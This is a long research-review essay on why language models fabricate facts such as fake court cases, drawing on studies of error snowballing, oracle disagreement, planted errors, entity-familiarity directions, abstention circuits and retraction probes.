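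Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. This is what one would expect if answering too early caused the errors, but the prompt also gave the models many more tokens to work in, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering early. The prompt made first errors rarer but didn't make GPT-4 any better at recovering from them. When GPT-4 still went wrong, it made further false claims to support its answer, and it rejected about 95% of those claims in a new session.

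Making GPT-4's output more random hardly reduced its errors. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, which it never does at zero. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7%.

In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat. It rejected 94% of its own false claims, but its error rate was still 67% with step-by-step prompting. They also combined three questions into one, for example by asking which of three states had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 got 60% wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong, often because the model again committed to answers before working them out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training text is part of the cause. People fix mistakes in a draft before they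 publish it, so the text rarely contains a false statement followed by its correction.

These experiments had old models solve reasoning puzzles, not invent court cases. The first tests date from April and May 2023, so the models are from about the same time as the one Schwartz used. But in the puzzles, a false flight contradicts a list in the prompt and a false factor contradicts arithmetic, whereas nothing in Schwartz's conversation contradicted *Varghese*. The experiments show that a model can make a false claim that supports an earlier one even when it would reject that claim if asked about it separately.

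### Disagreement with a stronger model

Long factual answers are closer to an invented court opinion. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models write such answers. Claude, using web search, then split each answer into separate claims and labeled each claim supported or unsupported. Most of the results come from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

At each position in the text, Chakrabarti compares the model's probabilities with those of an "oracle", a stronger model that reads the same text. The oracle is usually a larger member of the same family. For a candidate next token $x$, the disagreement between the model $M$ and the oracle $O$ is

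$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

It is positive when the model gives the token more probability than the oracle does. If we average over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, the second moment of $\delta$ (its mean square) splits into two parts:

$$E[\delta^2] = \underbrace{\left(E[\delta]\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

This holds for any random quantity. The bias, $E[\delta]$, is the average disagreement, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The risk measures how much the disagreement varies from one candidate token to another. The bias can also be written as

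$$E[\delta] = H(p_M, p_O) - H(p_M)$$

where $H(p_M)$ is the entropy of the model's own probabilities. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The other term, $H(p_M, p_O)$, is the oracle's average surprise at tokens drawn from the model.

Entropy is the only one of these quantities that can be calculated from the model's probabilities alone. Suppose a model is about to write a year and gives 0.9 to one year and 0.1 to another, so its entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If the oracle gives the same probabilities, $\delta$ is zero for both years, and the bias and risk are also zero. If the oracle gives 0.6 and 0.4 instead, $\delta$ is 0.41 for the first year and −1.39 for the second, the squared bias is 0.05, and the risk is 0.29. The entropy is still 0.33 because it depends only on the model's 0.9 and 0.1, so software that monitors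 only those two numbers can't distinguish the two cases.

The formula shows that nobody can calculate the risk of this kind of failure from the next-token probabilities alone. Chakrabarti goes too far in concluding that the failure is "invisible to the model itself". Other activity inside the network might still indicate the risk, and the model might reject the claim if asked about it separately, as GPT-4 usually did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

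### What happens just after a fabrication

Chakrabarti lined up many answers at the first token of their first unsupported claim. Entropy, bias and risk all jumped there. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B, with risk given as a square root:

| | Just before | At the first unsupported claim | Level it settles at | Time to lose half the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 tokens |
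| Bias | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 tokens |
| Risk | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 tokens |

In the four smaller Qwen3 models, half of the jump in entropy faded within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, while half of the jump in risk faded within 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. This is probably because an invented name is hard to predict but the words after it are easy. Once a model has written a false surname, it can assign high probability to a "v." and a company name, while a better-informed model still predicts different text.

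The jump in risk doesn't last long either. Its half-life is 4.4 tokens, or a few words, and only about 4% of it remains after 20 tokens. Both risk and entropy then settle slightly above their earlier levels. This is good evidence for a short stretch in which the model's uncertainty has dropped but the disagreement hasn't. It doesn't show that risk stays high through whole paragraphs of invented law.

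Chakrabarti also tested a detector called semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's different answers to one prompt disagree in meaning. It scored each unsupported claim against 25 answers by the same model. Unsupported claims that directly followed another scored 28% to 34% lower than the claim that began the run, and they were nearly four times as common. A detector like this would flag the start of a fabrication more readily than the details added to it. The lower scores may reflect the scoring method rather than hidden risk, because when none of the 25 answers mentions a narrow invented detail, they all count as neutral towards it and the score is low.

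### How long a run of false claims lasts

Chakrabarti next measured how often a claim was unsupported, depending on whether the claim just before it was supported. One version of the analysis used only "mixed" answers, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim, to limit the influence of topics that a model knew nothing about or knew perfectly.

These rates imply an expected run length. Let $p$ be the chance that an unsupported claim is followed by another, and assume that only the previous claim matters. A run has one unsupported claim to begin with, a second with probability $p$, a third with probability $p^2$, and so on:

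$$1 + p + p^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

For Qwen3-8B, $p$ is 0.50, so a run of unsupported claims lasts 2.0 claims on average. After a supported claim, the chance that the next is unsupported is only 0.29. If an unsupported claim did not affect the next one, the chance would stay at 0.29 and a run would last 1/(1 − 0.29), or 1.4 claims. The table shows the same calculation for the other model sizes, with the rates for mixed answers.

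| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported one | Ratio | Expected run | Expected run if the first error made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

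The ratio rises with model size from 1.08 to 1.71, which is one of the paper's main grounds for claiming that bigger models snowball faster. But the runs get shorter, from 5.0 claims to 2.0, and the part that snowballing could account for falls from about 1.2 extra claims to 0.6. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the two probabilities stays at about 0.2. The ratio rises mostly because larger models make fewer false claims after a true one. Larger models are also more accurate overall. On these prompts, 75% of Qwen3-32B's claims had support, against 37% for the 0.6B model.

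### Could hard topics explain the runs?

A model may make many errors in a row because the topic is hard, rather than because one error leads to the next. If it knows almost nothing about an obscure judge, most of what it writes about that judge will be wrong, whatever it wrote first.

Topic difficulty clearly matters. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio is 2.85 over all answers and 1.71 over mixed ones. Restricting the sample to mixed answers doesn't remove the problem, though, because one mixed answer may have a single error and another may be mostly errors. Suppose half the mixed answers are on easier topics, where 15% of claims are false, and half are on harder topics, where 59% are false. Suppose also that no claim has any effect on another, and that the answers are all equally long. Then

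$$P(\text{false after false}) = \frac{0.15^2 + 0.59^2}{0.15 + 0.59} \approx 0.50$$

$$P(\text{false after true}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.41 \times 0.59}{0.85 + 0.41} \approx 0.29$$

These match the Qwen3-8B figures and give a ratio of 1.71 without any snowballing. A false claim only makes it more likely that the topic is a hard one. I made up the two error rates to fit, but they are plausible.

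Difficulty can also change within an answer. Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims become more common towards the end. The rate rose by 14% from start to finish for Qwen3-0.6B and by 153% for Qwen3-32B, which began from a much lower rate. Snowballing would produce that pattern, but so would putting the best-known facts first. Similarly, *HalluHard* (2026) attributes a rise in hallucinations over later turns of a conversation to earlier errors, but the later questions may just be harder.

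Zhang and colleagues' design does better on this point. If a model rejects its own false claim in a new session, that claim wasn't too hard for it to judge. The difficulty of the original question explains the wrong "yes" or "no", but not the non-existent flight that follows. Their design lacks a version in which the model begins with the right answer and everything else stays the same.

### Reducing the risk term

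Chakrabarti's stronger evidence comes from changing the model's probabilities while it writes. Software watches for places where the model gives unusually little probability to the oracle's favorite token. Near each one, it replaces the model's probabilities with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement. The term with $\lambda$ lowers the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far above or below that average, which reduces the risk. The software sets $\nu$ so that the average of $\delta$ stays at $\mu$.

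With the best setting for each model, this cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly the same number of claims. Widening the spread didn't help in the four models where that test worked as intended, which suggests that the direction of the change matters.

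The topics were the same with and without the change, so hard topics can't explain the drop, but there are other reasons for caution. Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and for four of the six models those results come from only about twenty answers each. The oracle's probabilities also determine which tokens are disfavored, so a larger model's knowledge may explain part of the drop, even with the average disagreement held fixed. And the software intervened throughout each answer, on 16 to 48 tokens, so it may have prevented later false claims directly rather than by breaking a link to an earlier one.

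A second version of the intervention targets the link between two consecutive unsupported claims by changing only the words between them. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. But Chakrabarti selected pairs in which the second claim was unsupported, so any change that made the model write a different claim could only reduce the number of fabrications. For Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33% or 39% of them, depending on its strength, while the table of runs suggests that simply generating a new claim would give a supported one about half the time. The paper doesn't compare the two methods, and without that comparison I don't think the result is strong evidence that the intervention works.

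Chakrabarti is the study's only author and tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with their thinking mode off. The oracle is also a model, so it can share the smaller model's mistakes, especially when both come from the same family. Chakrabarti repeated the token-level analysis with an oracle from another family, DeepSeek-V3, and entropy again faded faster than the bias and risk did. The labels also came from a model, and no human checked a sample of them.

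### Planting the errors

The cleanest way to control for a topic's difficulty is for experimenters to place the errors themselves, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

In their task, the model keeps a running total. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and each turn names one or more words whose numbers the model must add to the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two is 57. If the next two are "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, the total becomes −39. The prompt contains all the knowledge the model needs, and nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time.

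Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with a made-up history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. If the history gives 50 instead of 57, and the next number is 10, then 60 is correct. This way, later answers aren't marked wrong just because they carry an early mistake forward.

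Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Longer conversations also lowered accuracy, since several models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history. Length had almost no effect on very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, but planted errors still made them less accurate. The additions were equally hard in every condition, so difficulty can't explain the effect of planted errors on this task.

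The running-total experiment also shows something a little different from snowballing in Zhang and colleagues' sense. An answer of "not prime" has to be supported with a factor, whereas a wrong total at turn 40 gives no reason to add incorrectly at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier replies like examples in a prompt and continues the pattern, including the errors. Both effects could have contributed to *Varghese*. A claimed holding has to be supported with reasoning, and a conversation already full of invented law may make further invention more likely. The running totals are evidence only for the second effect, and fairly indirect evidence, because adding numbers from a list doesn't depend on recalling anything from training.

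In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers as the assistant's own earlier replies, then had the model attempt the same problem again. Performance dropped by 38% on a set of math problems and 40% on coding, even for models as strong as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dropped further when the number of planted mistakes rose from one to five. In the multiple-choice tests on smaller models, the planted answer was a wrong option picked at random, so the choice of error didn't depend on the model's own weaknesses. However, a model that faces the same problem again can fail by repeating the planted answer, which is more like ChatGPT confirming that *Varghese* was real than like ChatGPT writing the opinion.

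Extra text alone doesn't seem to be the cause. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), adding small coding models' own failed attempt at a task to the prompt lowered their scores by 6.1 percentage points, while adding a similar amount of code from correct solutions to other tasks did not lower them.

There is good evidence that errors in the context cause further errors in sums, math problems and code. None of these experiments planted a fake court case and asked for its details, so we can only guess how large the effect would be there.

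### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before each reply. When Sinha and colleagues switched on this thinking mode in the Qwen3 models, planted errors no longer affected later answers, even when every earlier total was wrong. The reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Training for correct final answers may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the context, and the chat software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh.

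Simpler remedies were less effective. Prompting the Gemma 3 models, which lack such a mode, to work step by step didn't protect them. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns of the conversation helped, but only because this task never requires anything older than the last total.

Reasoning models can also recover from errors in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems in math, science and logic that nine open models had all solved. They cut off each model's reasoning partway, inserted a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact, and let the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, but less reliably when the error came early. Recovery often began with an expression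 of doubt such as "wait". When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell.

A correction from outside can help as well. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that use software tools to carry out tasks, after an earlier model had saved a wrong value. The next model got 66% of the remaining items right when it was given a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when a note of the same length contained no useful information. Rewriting the history to show the correct value being saved from the start, while the wrong value was still in the system, lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

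In all these tests, the model could either work out the right answer again, for instance by redoing an addition or checking a step of algebra, or find it in its context. But a model without a search tool cannot determine by reasoning whether the Eleventh Circuit decided a case called *Varghese*. At most, it can recognize that it has no information about that name and stop there.

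## How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Language models have an internal signal for whether they recognize a name, and researchers can make a model more likely to answer or abstain by changing that signal. But the signal tracks how familiar a name is, and a model can recognize a name without having the facts needed to answer a question about it. A fake case like *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* makes a model more likely to answer when it should abstain, because the airline is real even though the lawsuit is invented.

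### Finding the signal

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for something in these numbers that differs between names the model has facts about and names it doesn't.

The raw numbers are hard to interpret, because each one plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a list $x$ as a sum of pieces from a large dictionary:

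$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, $a_j$ is the strength of that pattern in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce $x$ accurately while keeping nearly all the $a_j$ at zero. Since only a few directions are active at once, many directions match something a person can name.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. Then they compared how often each direction was active on the last token of an unknown name and of a known one:

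$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A direction that was active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. They computed a score for each of the four types of name and picked the direction whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out directions that worked for only one type, such as songs. They found a "known" direction by reversing the subtraction. The directions that separated the names best were in the middle layers.

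The "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", all slight alterations of famous names. So, at least in Gemma 2, a name doesn't automatically register as known because it is made of familiar words.

### Changing the signal

To test whether the signal affects behavior, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a direction to the model's numbers while it read the question:

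$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to that direction, it declined much less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The additions were also large, about twice the size of the numbers they were added to.

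The signal also affects how the model looks up facts. A few of its attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads draw more on known names than on unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction made them draw less even on famous names.

The autoencoders were trained on Gemma 2 before its chat training, yet the directions they found also changed how the chat model behaved. Apparently, pretraining produced a signal for recognizing names, and chat training then connected it to declining to answer.

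A newer model shows a stronger effect in both directions. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, added a familiarity direction at a single layer of Gemma-4-12B. Pushing one way raised the abstention rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing the other way lowered it on unknown names from 73% to zero. In every model family in the study, the internal numbers differed between real and invented names, but only Gemma-4-12B abstained without such a push, so a model can have the signal and still answer.

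### Michael Batkin and Andrej Karpathy

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to abstain unless something stops it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research by the company that develops Claude, the model has a circuit that is "on" by default and leads it to reply that it has too little information. Features for known names and known answers suppress this circuit. (A feature is a learned internal pattern, much like the directions above.)

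When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers treated as unknown, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess. The default of saying "I don't know" seems to come from chat training, because the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball when the researchers left out the chat format.

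The researchers then studied a fabrication that occurred without any interference. They asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a colleague of theirs, it declined. Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a Karpathy paper too.

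Claude recognized Karpathy's name, and the evidence suggests that this was enough to suppress its default "I don't know", even though it couldn't name one of his papers. Once it was going to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a sensible guess. This is the study's most useful example for understanding fake cases, because lawyers also tend to mention famous names when asking for something specific that the model may not have.

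The evidence comes from one model and a handful of short prompts, and the explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, as it should have been if the simple explanation were right. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

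### Is abstaining really the default?

Other models look different. The ten open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied had 3 to 14 billion parameters and faced 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The researchers divided the possible first tokens of a reply into 17 that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", and all the rest. The margin between answering and abstaining is the difference between the top score in each group:

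$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the group of abstention tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ is all other tokens. A positive margin favors answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$). The sign of the margin at the first token matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

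The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components, plus a small remainder, so it can be tracked layer by layer. For unanswerable questions, the running total favored answering through the first 80% of the network, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When the model abstained, the total dropped sharply only after that point. This looks like the reverse of Claude's default, but the running total counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores, and an early component can also affect them by changing what later ones compute.

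Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They ran the training once with pressure to keep every gate open and once with pressure to close them all. They call the components whose gates resisted the pressure, a median of 5.2% of the total, the Commit-Abstain Circuit. They conclude that components that promote an answer act early, while those that promote abstention act late and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

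The labels on those components are less reliable than that conclusion suggests. A component counts as "abstention-promoting" if it adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The paper's worked example gets this label even though it pushes towards answering on both kinds of question. And when the researchers removed the "commitment-promoting" components, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. If those components mainly promoted answers, removing them should have made the model abstain more often. They seem to provide much of the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

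The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable held-out questions, slightly more often than they leaned towards answering the unanswerable ones. A small network trained on the circuit's activity cut that 32% to 12.7% and made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often overall. The circuit's activity therefore contained information about whether to answer that the models didn't fully use.

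The study makes it doubtful that every model defaults to "I can't answer" and needs a familiar name to override that default. But it doesn't show that name recognition works differently from Anthropic's account, because none of the three benchmarks tests invented names. Their unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, or about a text that lacks the answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) adds to that doubt. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before its training data ended, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. It got about two thirds of the obscure ones wrong and never abstained on them. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. This small model seems to answer by default, and a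 recent date seems to trigger abstention more than a gap in its knowledge does.

Kazei also shifted the model's internal numbers so that most of its wrong answers began like abstentions. Only about a third of those replies ended as abstentions, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal numbers also produced abstentions about a third of the time. Shifting the numbers the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers and left correct answers unchanged, so the direction affects whether the model attempts an answer but not which facts it can recall.

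How readily a model says "I don't know" probably depends on how its developer trained it. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had confidently answered wrong. Nobody has published this kind of analysis of the ChatGPT model that Schwartz used in 2023, so we don't know whether it declined to answer by default.

### Invented terms and events

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to things that don't exist but sound as if they might. Their software recombined parts of real terms and names, producing 62,411 items such as "contempt bonis" (a legal term) and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Then they asked models, without web search, whether each item existed, what it was, and when and where it happened or began.

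A separate model judged whether each reply abstained, and every reply that didn't counted as a hallucination. These are the rates on a subset of invented events, works and places:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
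| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

GPT-OSS 20B had the widest gap between the two kinds of question. It rarely said yes when asked directly whether an invented thing existed, but it named a location four times out of five when asked where the thing was. A question like "Where did it take place?" presupposes that the event happened, just as a request to see a court's opinion presupposes that the court wrote one. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B said North Tarrytown, New York, and called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

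A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model can tell what exists. Llama 3.1 8B also abstained unusually often on real, common things. The scoring also counts a model as hallucinating if it answers about a similar real term without saying so, but not if it abstains and then adds something false. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand, 17.2% contained false information about something related.

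Specialized legal training didn't help in the one legal model tested. SaulLM-7B, a version of Mistral 7B with further training on legal text, failed to abstain on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general model. The extra training may have made legal vocabulary more familiar to the model without teaching it which terms are real, but this is a guess. In medicine, one specialized model did better than its general counterpart and another did worse.

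### Obscure real things can be harder than invented ones

If the internal signal measures familiarity, an obscure real name should be a problem too. The *HalluHard* paper, which introduced a benchmark of three-turn conversations, also reports a separate experiment with 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, it used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for invented ones. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, but both the work and the artist are invented.

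The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. The paper attributes this to the few traces that obscure items, unlike invented ones, have left in the training data. These traces put the model in what the paper calls a "dangerous middle zone", where a guess has some chance of being right. The experiment didn't measure the traces, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the Karpathy example well.

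Other results complicate the comparison. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study mainly of Polish language models, also asked Gemma-4-12B about athletes. The model abstained in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. It did so for slightly more obscure athletes than invented ones, though a difference of four names out of 42 is small. The study concludes that the signal reflects how familiar a name is rather than whether the person exists.

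Jung and Gonen also found that abstention rates on rare real things and on nonexistent things were correlated across models and question types (0.78). The correlation was only 0.31 for common things. This doesn't contradict *HalluHard*, because two rates can rise and fall together while one stays higher.

How researchers invent names may explain some of the disagreement. "Delta Air train crash" contains most of an airline's name, while the invented painting's name has no famous part, so the crash could plausibly be more familiar to a model even though neither exists. No study here tested this directly by varying only the number of real parts in an invented name.

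### A fake case made of real parts

A fake case is often closer to the train crash than to the painting. The cases in *Mata* named real airlines, including Delta, KLM and United, and *Varghese* also named a real court and real judges. So a question about *Varghese* contains several names a model is likely to recognize, along with a lawsuit it can't have any facts about.

Familiar words alone may not be enough, since Gemma 2 treated the altered film title "20 Angry Men" as unknown. But that title doesn't contain a complete real name, while *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* ends with one. Ferrando and colleagues measured their signal on the last token of a name, so the "known" direction might respond to the airline there even if the model has never encountered the case. This is an inference, because they didn't test case names.

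*Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* should be even riskier, because a real Supreme Court decision has that name. If ChatGPT worked at all like Claude, recognizing the name could have suppressed an "I don't know" answer, as recognizing Karpathy's name did. ChatGPT would then have had to invent the details of an Eleventh Circuit ruling that never happened.

None of these studies tested whether a fake name becomes familiar to a model once it has appeared in the conversation. The studies that looked inside models used single questions rather than conversations. The *HalluHard* conversations come closest, since some false references from a model's first reply reappeared in later ones, but the paper doesn't measure whether the model had come to recognize them.

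By the time Schwartz asked for the *Varghese* opinion, the context already contained ChatGPT's claims about the court and the ruling. Models routinely answer questions about people they have never encountered when the prompt includes a biography, so text in the context must be able to override abstention. ChatGPT's earlier claims could have had the same effect. Schwartz's request also presupposed that the opinion existed, and such presuppositions made fabrication more common in most of the models that Jung and Gonen tested.

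But this could happen even if the model still registers *Varghese* as unfamiliar. It might answer anyway because it has material in the context to work with or because its earlier reply presented the case as real. Both explanations predict more invented detail, so we can't tell them apart from a chat record like Schwartz's.

An experiment could test whether a conversation makes an invented case name familiar to the model. Researchers could give Gemma 2 the name in a first question, then repeat it after the model's own false description of the case, a description supplied by the user, or unrelated text of the same length. If the "known" direction became more active only after a description, that would support the idea. If its activity stayed the same while abstentions fell, something else in the model would have to explain the drop.

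## Asking a model whether the case it cited is real

Language models seldom take back a false statement unprompted, even when they have the facts to reject it. Asking "are you sure?" is an unreliable check, because models sometimes confirm their fabrications and sometimes abandon correct answers. Asking separate questions about the case in new conversations is more informative, but it still tests only what the model has stored.

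### Continuing after a wrong answer

A model retracts when it acknowledges that something it has just said is wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters retract without being asked. They used two sets of questions that models often get wrong. In the first, the model had to name someone with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. In the second, it was given the name of a celebrity's parent and had to name a child of that parent.

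Yang and Jia collected each model's wrong answers, then asked the model separate questions about each one. If it had named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, they asked it where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to catch every mistake in the test. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea when they checked whether a model rejects its false claims in a new session. Yang and Jia then put the question and the wrong answer back into the context, as if the model had just written the answer, and let it continue.

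The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. They seldom retracted right answers, so 77% to 99% of the answers they retracted were wrong. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions.

These rates depend heavily on wording. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of wrong answers after "Name an association football player who was born in Naples, Italy" and similar prompts. The rate was 46% when the prompts began "Can you name", and 6% when they ended "Just name one". The model often stopped right after the name, which left no room for a retraction. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, the rate on birthplace questions rose to 57%. Stopping early is only part of the explanation, though, because the extra word made no difference on the celebrity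 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B retracted only 11% of its wrong birthplace answers even though it almost never stopped early.

A fake case is probably harder for a model to retract than a wrong birthplace. After giving the wrong birthplace for Hillary Clinton, a model may go on to write "born in Chicago", which contradicts its answer. But it has no stored facts about *Varghese* that could contradict what it wrote, so it can only add details that fit.

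### The signal behind a retraction

Yang and Jia then looked for something inside the models that separates the answers they retract from those they don't. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers $h$ at the end of an answer into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

They fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to 2,400 short quiz answers, half of them wrong, so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. None of the quiz material involved retraction. They then applied the probe to the models' own answers from the continuation test.

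The probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones there, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Answers with low scores tended to be retracted. Yang and Jia call the score the model's "belief" at that moment, as opposed to what it answers when asked separately. The word labels a pattern of numbers, which might reflect how well an answer seems to fit the question. Three measures of how unsure Llama 3.1 8B was about its answer predicted retraction barely better than chance, so the pattern isn't ordinary uncertainty.

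To test whether the pattern causes retraction, they computed a direction in each layer by subtracting the average internal numbers for wrong quiz answers from those for right ones. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that direction at the last token of the model's answer, much as Ferrando and colleagues did with their "known" and "unknown" directions.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model retracted.

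| Model | Questions | No change | Pushed towards "wrong" | Pushed towards "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Birthplace | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Celebrity | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Birthplace | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Celebrity | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Birthplace | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Celebrity | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0% |

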